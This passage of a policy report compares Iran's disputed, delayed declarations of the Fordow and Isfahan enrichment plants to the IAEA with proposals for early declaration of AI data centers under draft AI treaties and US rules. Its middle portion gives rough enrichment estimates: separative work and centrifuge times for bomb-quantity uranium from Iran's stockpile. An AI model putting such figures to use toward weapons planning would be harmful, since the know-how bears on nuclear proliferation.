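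The IAEA tried again on 6 February 2026, asking Iran to arrange the cancelled visit. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks". On 18 February the IAEA offered to examine the design information first, at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organization if Iran preferred. This would not have required a visit to a damaged tunnel, but Iran did not arrange it.

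In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it still did not know the plant's exact location, its safeguards status or whether it contained any nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan that was targeted in the bombing. Grossi said in March that much of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was in the same complex.

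| | Fordow | Isfahan |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's notice to the IAEA | 21 September 2009 | 12 June 2025 |
| Visit first planned for | 25 October 2009 | 13 June 2025 |
| First inspection of the plant | 26 October 2009, five weeks after the notice | None by November 2026, 17 months after the notice |
| Design information | Preliminary questionnaire within four weeks | The IAEA has examined none |
| Location | Western governments knew it before the notice | The IAEA does not know it exactly |
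| Nuclear material | None, by Iran's account, which samples supported | Unknown |

Iran at first offered access faster at Isfahan than at Fordow. The war explains why the first visit to the Isfahan plant did not take place, but not why Iran has never told the IAEA where the plant is. For Fordow, several governments also gave the agency a detailed design that it could compare with Iran's. No government is known to have done so for Isfahan.

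An early notice would have mattered more at Isfahan than at Fordow. If Iran had reported the Isfahan plant when it decided to build it, inspectors could have seen the halls before the war and recorded what equipment was in them. But Iran now has a stronger reason for secrecy than it had in 2009. When it argued in 2007 that design information would help an attacker, the attack was hypothetical, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its declared enrichment plants. The bombing shows the value of a site that nobody can find, though it does not show that the IAEA leaked anything, because the bombed sites had been public knowledge for years.

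The uranium Iran has accumulated makes an enrichment plant at an unknown location more worrying than Fordow was. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent by 13 June 2025. Enriching part of this stock to 90 percent for one bomb would take about 36 separative work units for a 16 kg design and 62 for a 27.8 kg design, if the waste still contains 20 percent uranium-235. Starting from 3.5 percent uranium, the larger design would take 1,328. At their 2011 rate, 3,000 IR-1 centrifuges could enrich the 60 percent uranium for one bomb in about 6 to 10 days, and 200 could do it in three to five months. These times exclude setting up the cascades and turning the gas into metal. A plant far too small to alarm anyone in 2009 would now be large enough to enrich uranium for a bomb, provided that Iran still has the stock and can use it.

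### The strike on Fordow

The United States joined the bombing on 22 June 2025 and attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. At Fordow, American aircraft dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs designed to explode deep underground. Grossi said he expected very significant damage because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration. Albright and Brannan had argued in 2009 that a plant deep in a mountain might survive bombing. The tunnels may have protected Fordow from lighter weapons. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials later said the country had stopped enriching because of the damage at Fordow and Natanz.

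No inspector has entered Fordow since the strike, so outsiders know its condition only from satellite images and Iran's statements. In February 2026 the IAEA reported activity at the plant but could not confirm its nature or purpose. FDD, citing the Institute for Science and International Security, reported no significant activity there in the weeks after mid-June.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's June report listed new damage to the entrance buildings of the large enrichment plant at Natanz, a structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr reactor, and the heavy water plant near Arak, but none at Fordow.

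### The Islamabad memorandum

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 to end the war and start negotiations on a final agreement. The text, which Iran Watch published as *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), does not require Iran to declare new facilities and does not mention Code 3.1. In paragraph 8 Iran reaffirms that it will not obtain or develop nuclear weapons, and the two sides agree to settle what happens to its enriched uranium, at a minimum by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision.

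Paragraph 9 comes closest to a rule on new facilities. It says Iran "will maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until there is a final deal. Fortune (2026) quoted an explanation that the negotiators wanted Iran to make no further advances. FDD called continued work at Pickaxe Mountain a clear violation. That reading is reasonable if the tunnels are part of the nuclear program, as they would be if they housed a centrifuge workshop. But the paragraph does not mention construction, and Iran could argue that the status quo included projects already under way. The memorandum also sets no baseline, and without access the IAEA could not establish what the status quo was on the day of signing or whether Iran had kept to it.

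The final deal could also weaken the legal basis for the modified Code 3.1. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany completed a procedure in the 2015 deal, known as snapback, that brought back the earlier Security Council resolutions. The Board therefore treats the 2010 order to apply the modified code as binding again, but Iran, Russia and China do not accept that the resolutions were restored. In paragraph 7 of the memorandum, the United States commits to ending all sanctions, including the UN resolutions, as part of the final deal. Iran would then again be under no Council order to follow the modified code, unless the negotiators wrote it into the deal or into the Council resolution meant to endorse the deal.

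The truce soon broke down. *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (Reuters, 2026) reported on 24 June that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026), published in a July/August issue, described a resurgence in fighting. Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks after signing it.

### Monitoring under threat of attack

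Iran was already arguing before the second war that it could not allow normal inspections while it was in danger. On 2 February 2026 it wrote to the IAEA that attacks and continuing threats had made the normal implementation of safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Grossi replied the next day that Iran could not make its cooperation conditional on the removal of perceived threats.

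Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, gave the Board the fullest legal argument on 9 September, relying on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (Najafi 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*). Article 61 allows a state to suspend a treaty obligation while the loss of something indispensable makes the obligation temporarily impossible to perform. Article 62 applies when an unforeseen change in circumstances radically transforms what a state still has to do. Najafi pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. He said Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but was unable to perform them.

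This argument is strongest for visits to bombed tunnels during a war and much weaker for providing information. Iran could tell the IAEA by letter where the Isfahan plant is and what has become of its uranium. It may fear that this would help an attacker, which would explain its reluctance, but it could still comply. The threats also did not stop Iran from admitting inspectors to its undamaged facilities between the two wars. Najafi's claim that Iran had suspended nothing is hard to reconcile with a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA that Iran's president signed in July 2025. France, Germany, Britain and the United States replied in a joint statement that the agency saw no technical or nuclear safety reason to stay away (Farrey, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*). The danger of attack also cannot explain why Iran stopped applying the modified Code 3.1 in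 February 2021, when its stated grievance was sanctions.

At the same Board meeting, the four governments introduced a resolution to report the June 2025 finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, a step the Board had put off for more than a year. They argued in a speech, published by the UK government as *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the IAEA's Statute made the report mandatory. Ford had made the same argument about Fordow in 2009. But the Board had never found Iran in non-compliance over Fordow. Its findings in 2005 and 2025 were about undeclared nuclear material and activities, so it has yet to find a state in non-compliance for declaring a plant too late.

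Since the second war began, inspectors have been able to visit only the power plant at Bushehr, in June and again from 12 to 15 September. In October Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In November Iran wrote to the IAEA that even talks on resuming inspections could not go ahead while President Donald Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program, and stressed the need for confidentiality, as it had in 2007. It promised to resume fully implementing its safeguards obligations as soon as "legal and actual conditions permit it".

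At the Board on 19 November, the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Ten days later Eslami added another condition. Iran's state-run Press TV reported in *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026) that he had ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes.

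## Rules on when a new AI data center must be declared

Iran and the IAEA disagreed over how early a government must report a facility it is planning or building, and proposals for international agreements on AI raise the same question. Governments have not concluded any such agreement, but researchers have published drafts, several of which borrow from nuclear safeguards. Under these drafts, governments would declare data centers and inspectors would track computer chips.

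### Why the proposals rely on declared data centers

Companies train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialized chips that run together for months. These chips are expensive, and very few companies can make them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the advanced processors inside them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

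Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. Their draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. To enforce these limits, inspectors would need to know what AI chips are doing, but they cannot yet rely on remote monitoring because owners could probably bypass current chips' security features. Scher and colleagues think better features are two to five years away, and until then they want the chips kept in known places that inspectors can visit.

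The draft covers any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's widely used H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

### What the draft treaty requires of new data centers

Under Article V, each government would have 120 days after the treaty enters into force to find every cluster above this size, move it into a declared facility and register it. The government would record the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where available, and update the register at least every 90 days.

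Under the draft's articles on chips, a government would have to declare any data center built later by the time the site held a cluster above the limit. It would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the transfer. But because the articles set no deadline based on the decision to build or the start of construction, a government could put up a very large building, connect it to the power grid and leave it empty without telling inspectors. The original Code 3.1 had the same gap, although it normally required 180 days' notice instead of 14.

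The gap matters less if inspectors know where all the chips are. Article VI would have them track every new AI chip from the factory to its installation in a declared cluster, so nobody could fill a secret building with new chips unless the tracking failed. Chips hidden before the treaty began are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. Satellites can reliably spot a data center that draws more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

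Scher and colleagues concede that moving the chips into declared facilities could take longer than finding them, because governments might first have to build more data center space. Some governments would therefore start building soon after signing, and Article V would not require them to tell inspectors about the work.

Other proposals also focus on chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight of these proposals into categories. Seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations, but none of the categories is advance notice of construction.

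### Design checks and hardware inventories

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, considered adapting the IAEA's design information verification to data centers. Inspectors would visit during construction to check that the builder was not adding hidden rooms for undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues list this among 15 supplementary measures, which they consider too narrow or too easy to evade to be relied on alone. They put more weight on security features in the chips, devices that record network traffic or power use, whistleblowers, national intelligence and staff interviews, none of which requires inspectors to see the building go up.

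*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an earlier study by Baker, gives planning inspections as the other purpose of these checks. This may be a better reason for early notice of data centers than the search for hidden rooms. Devices that record network traffic and power use have to fit a building's cabling and electrical supply, which is easier to arrange while the plans can still change. The IAEA made a similar argument about nuclear plants in 1992. The argument is weaker for data centers, where Baker and colleagues expect that operators could add some of these devices to existing hardware.

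*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is the physical inventory listing, an itemized list of all the nuclear material at a plant. In the AI version, a company would confidentially list the chips, servers, networking and cooling equipment in use at a data center. Krawec rated this idea's feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such lists. Even if one did, a list of equipment in use would give no warning of a data center still under construction.

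Krawec was more optimistic about a public database of news reports, government publications and company announcements, which independent researchers could set up without anyone's permission. Epoch AI has already done something similar. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that it used permits, company documents and satellite images to identify facilities that hold 15 percent of the world's advanced AI chips. Outsiders can therefore find some data centers without a declaration, though Epoch AI looked only for large ones that nobody was trying hard to hide.

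### Two American proposals for advance notice

Two proposals for domestic rules in the United States deal with timing more directly. Neither was meant to verify a treaty.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report every quarter any large computing cluster they planned to acquire or develop within the next six months. Quarterly reports would have given the government between three and six months' notice. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, and the department estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. It wanted the information to judge whether American industry could supply the military with advanced AI, and it would have kept the reports confidential.

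The department based the proposal on an executive order of October 2023. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, says the order has since been repealed. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as not finalized in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from that November.

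The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that Representative LaMonica McIver and eight colleagues introduced in April 2026. Developers would have to announce a planned AI data center at least 180 days before taking a "definitive step" to establish it. The bill defines this as "an overt, verifiable action" that shows a significant financial or legal commitment, and gives five examples:

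- signing a binding purchase, lease or option for land zoned or designated for an AI data center;
- signing a binding contract with an electric utility for the power;
- starting substantial work on the site, such as excavation;
- applying for final approval of the site plan, or receiving critical environmental permits;
- placing orders that cannot be cancelled for equipment with long delivery times, such as generators and chillers.

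The 180 days are meant to give local communities "time to organize and respond", according to Rep. McIver's office (2026). The bill would require developers to disclose the location, the resources needed and the environmental impact to the public and local elected officials. They would not have to state how many chips they planned to install or what they would train. The Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, would enforce the law. Congress had not enacted this or any other bill on data center reporting by May 2026, according to the Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers*.

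The deadline is the same length as in the original Code 3.1, but it is counted from a much earlier event, so a developer would have to report before buying the land.

### An illustration with a two-year build

The dates in this example are invented. A company decides on 1 January 2027 to build a large data center and breaks ground on 1 July. Construction takes two years. The first chips arrive on 1 April 2029, and the company starts training a model on 1 July 2029. The table shows how much warning inspectors would get if the company had to report on the day of each event.

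| Event that triggers the report | Date | Notice before the first chips arrive | Notice before first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 1 January 2027 | 27 months | 30 months |
| Groundbreaking | 1 July 2027 | 21 months | 24 months |
| First chip delivery | 1 April 2029 | None | 3 months |
| First use | 1 July 2029 | None; the report comes 3 months after the chips | None |

If the rules require declaration at the decision to build, inspectors can still ask for changes to the design. If they require it at groundbreaking, inspectors can check the rooms and cabling as workers put them in. If they require it only when the chips arrive, inspectors can count the chips but must accept the building as built.

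Declaring a data center only when it is first used would be almost worthless. Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for 16 H100s, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass their upper limit in less than three hours if the work divided perfectly among the chips. Their draft would require inspectors to approve any large run in advance, but the inspectors would need to have their monitoring in place before the run began.

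Applied to the same dates, the draft treaty's 14-day deadline would require notice by 18 March 2029, when the building was almost finished. A deadline of 180 days before the chips arrived, modeled on the original Code 3.1, would fall on 3 October 2028, after 15 months of construction.

Under the Commerce Department's rule, the reporting deadline would have depended on when a company started "developing" a cluster. The company would have had to report by 15 January 2027 if development began with construction, or by 15 October 2028 if it began with the purchase of chips. This ambiguity could have let the company choose the later date.

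The House bill would change the schedule, because a company that announced its plan on the day of the decision could not sign a binding contract for land or power until 30 June 2027, the day before it planned to break ground.

### What a drafter would have to settle

Requiring declaration when the decision to build is made gives the longest warning, but that decision is hard to date, as it was at Fordow. Governments and companies also announce projects they may not have decided on, as Iran probably did with its ten enrichment plants. Chip deliveries are much easier to date, but they come late. The House bill's list of visible commitments seems the most useful model for a treaty, because contracts, permits and equipment orders usually carry dates and involve another party. A treaty could require notice at the first of these commitments and, like the modified Code 3.1, more detail as the design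 develops.

Even with visible triggers, inspectors would need a right to see the evidence. Iran's Safeguards Agreement gave the IAEA no clear right to know the date of Iran's decision. An AI treaty could require the declaration to include the date of the decision and the supporting documents. It would also need a rule for data centers already under construction when it takes effect. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers existing clusters of chips, so a half-finished building with no chips would not be subject to the 120-day deadline.

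The treaty also needs to say clearly whether its technical annexes are binding. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition of an AI chip and many monitoring methods to annexes. They put their suggested numbers in the main text for clarity, but expect that a real treaty might keep such details separate, as nuclear safeguards do. In Iran's case, that separation led to the argument over whether the Subsidiary Arrangements were binding. Drafters could prevent this with one sentence, like the Chemical Weapons Convention's statement that its annexes form an integral part of the treaty.

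An AI treaty would also have to specify who can change its technical rules. In Iran's case both sides had to agree, which left room for a dispute over what Iran had accepted in 2003. Under the draft AI treaty, the head of a technical body could change the size of cluster that governments must declare in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China. No government could then claim that it had never accepted the new rule, but governments outside the Council might be less willing to join a treaty that others could rewrite.

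Iran's return to the 1976 text shows why a treaty should address suspension. It could forbid a government from suspending the reporting rule on its own, or allow suspension only after notice and a ruling by an arbitrator. It could also state that suspension does not bring an older rule back into force, and that a government must still report any data center it began before the suspension. These clauses would leave a government with fewer legal arguments, though they would not stop a determined one.

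A government might also suspend the rule because it feared an attack, as Iran said it did in 2007. Scher and colleagues want chips concentrated in declared facilities partly so that other governments could disable them more easily if a country broke the treaty. Fear of such an attack could lead a government to keep a new site secret, as Iran did, and early notice would leave the site exposed for longer. Keeping design details confidential would help only a little, because the location of a large data center is hard to hide.

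### Where the comparison fails

Iran's government owned Fordow, built it and had the duty to report it. With an AI data center, one company may own the building, another may own the chips, and a third may train the models. The House bill would require these companies to issue a joint disclosure and would hold each of them responsible. A treaty would bind governments, so each would need a domestic law that made companies report early enough for the government to meet its own deadline. Voluntary reporting is unlikely to be enough. When the US Energy Information Administration ran a pilot survey in 2021, only one of 20 private data centers responded, according to the Compute Law Blog.

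Private ownership can also make a project easier to date. If a company needs a permit to build, the government's authorization is public and dated, so inspectors need not find out when the company's board decided to build. This would not work for a secret government project, the case most like Fordow.

Data centers may also leave much less time for detection. By Iran's account, Fordow was to take more than three years to build, and American intelligence agencies watched the site for several years before they were confident of its purpose. A data center needs no tunnels, and a company can put one in an existing building. If that took six months, a deadline of 180 days before the chips arrived would fall at about the start of the work, and rules modeled on the two versions of Code 3.1 would require a declaration at nearly the same time.

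Ordinary data centers pose a further difficulty. They already have the power, cooling and network connections that AI chips need, so an operator can replace some servers with AI chips without any construction visible to satellites. The House bill covers retrofitted and leased buildings as well as new ones. Under the draft treaty, the chips would trigger the duty to declare, which suits conversions better than a rule based on construction. Iran also described Fordow as a conversion, but turning a shelter into an enrichment plant took far more work than replacing servers would.

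A rule about construction makes no sense for the smallest clusters. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the draft treaty's limit, and they fit in a single room. Connecting two smaller groups of chips with a fast enough cable could also create a covered cluster. A treaty could require early notice only for large data centers and rely on chip tracking for the rest. Scher and colleagues discuss similar tiers for initial declarations, with 10 days for data centers above 100,000 H100s and another 30 days for those above 10,000.

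AI also has no real counterpart to nuclear material. At an enrichment plant, a shortage of uranium suggests that someone has diverted some. Chips are easier to count than uranium gas because each can carry a serial number, but counting them does not show how they have been used. The same chips can run an approved model one day and train a forbidden one the next, and the operator can copy the trained model and send it elsewhere. Baker and colleagues describe the closest equivalent, in which inspectors compare the computing work an operator declares with the total they estimate from measurements such as power use. This check depends on methods that researchers have not fully developed.

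The amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three every year, according to estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would fall to about a ninth during a two-year build. A data center too small to need declaring when construction began could therefore be large enough to matter when it opened. Scher and colleagues want to ban the research behind this trend. If the ban failed, governments would have to keep lowering the size at which they declare clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that the search for hidden chips would become unworkable before any other part of enforcement.
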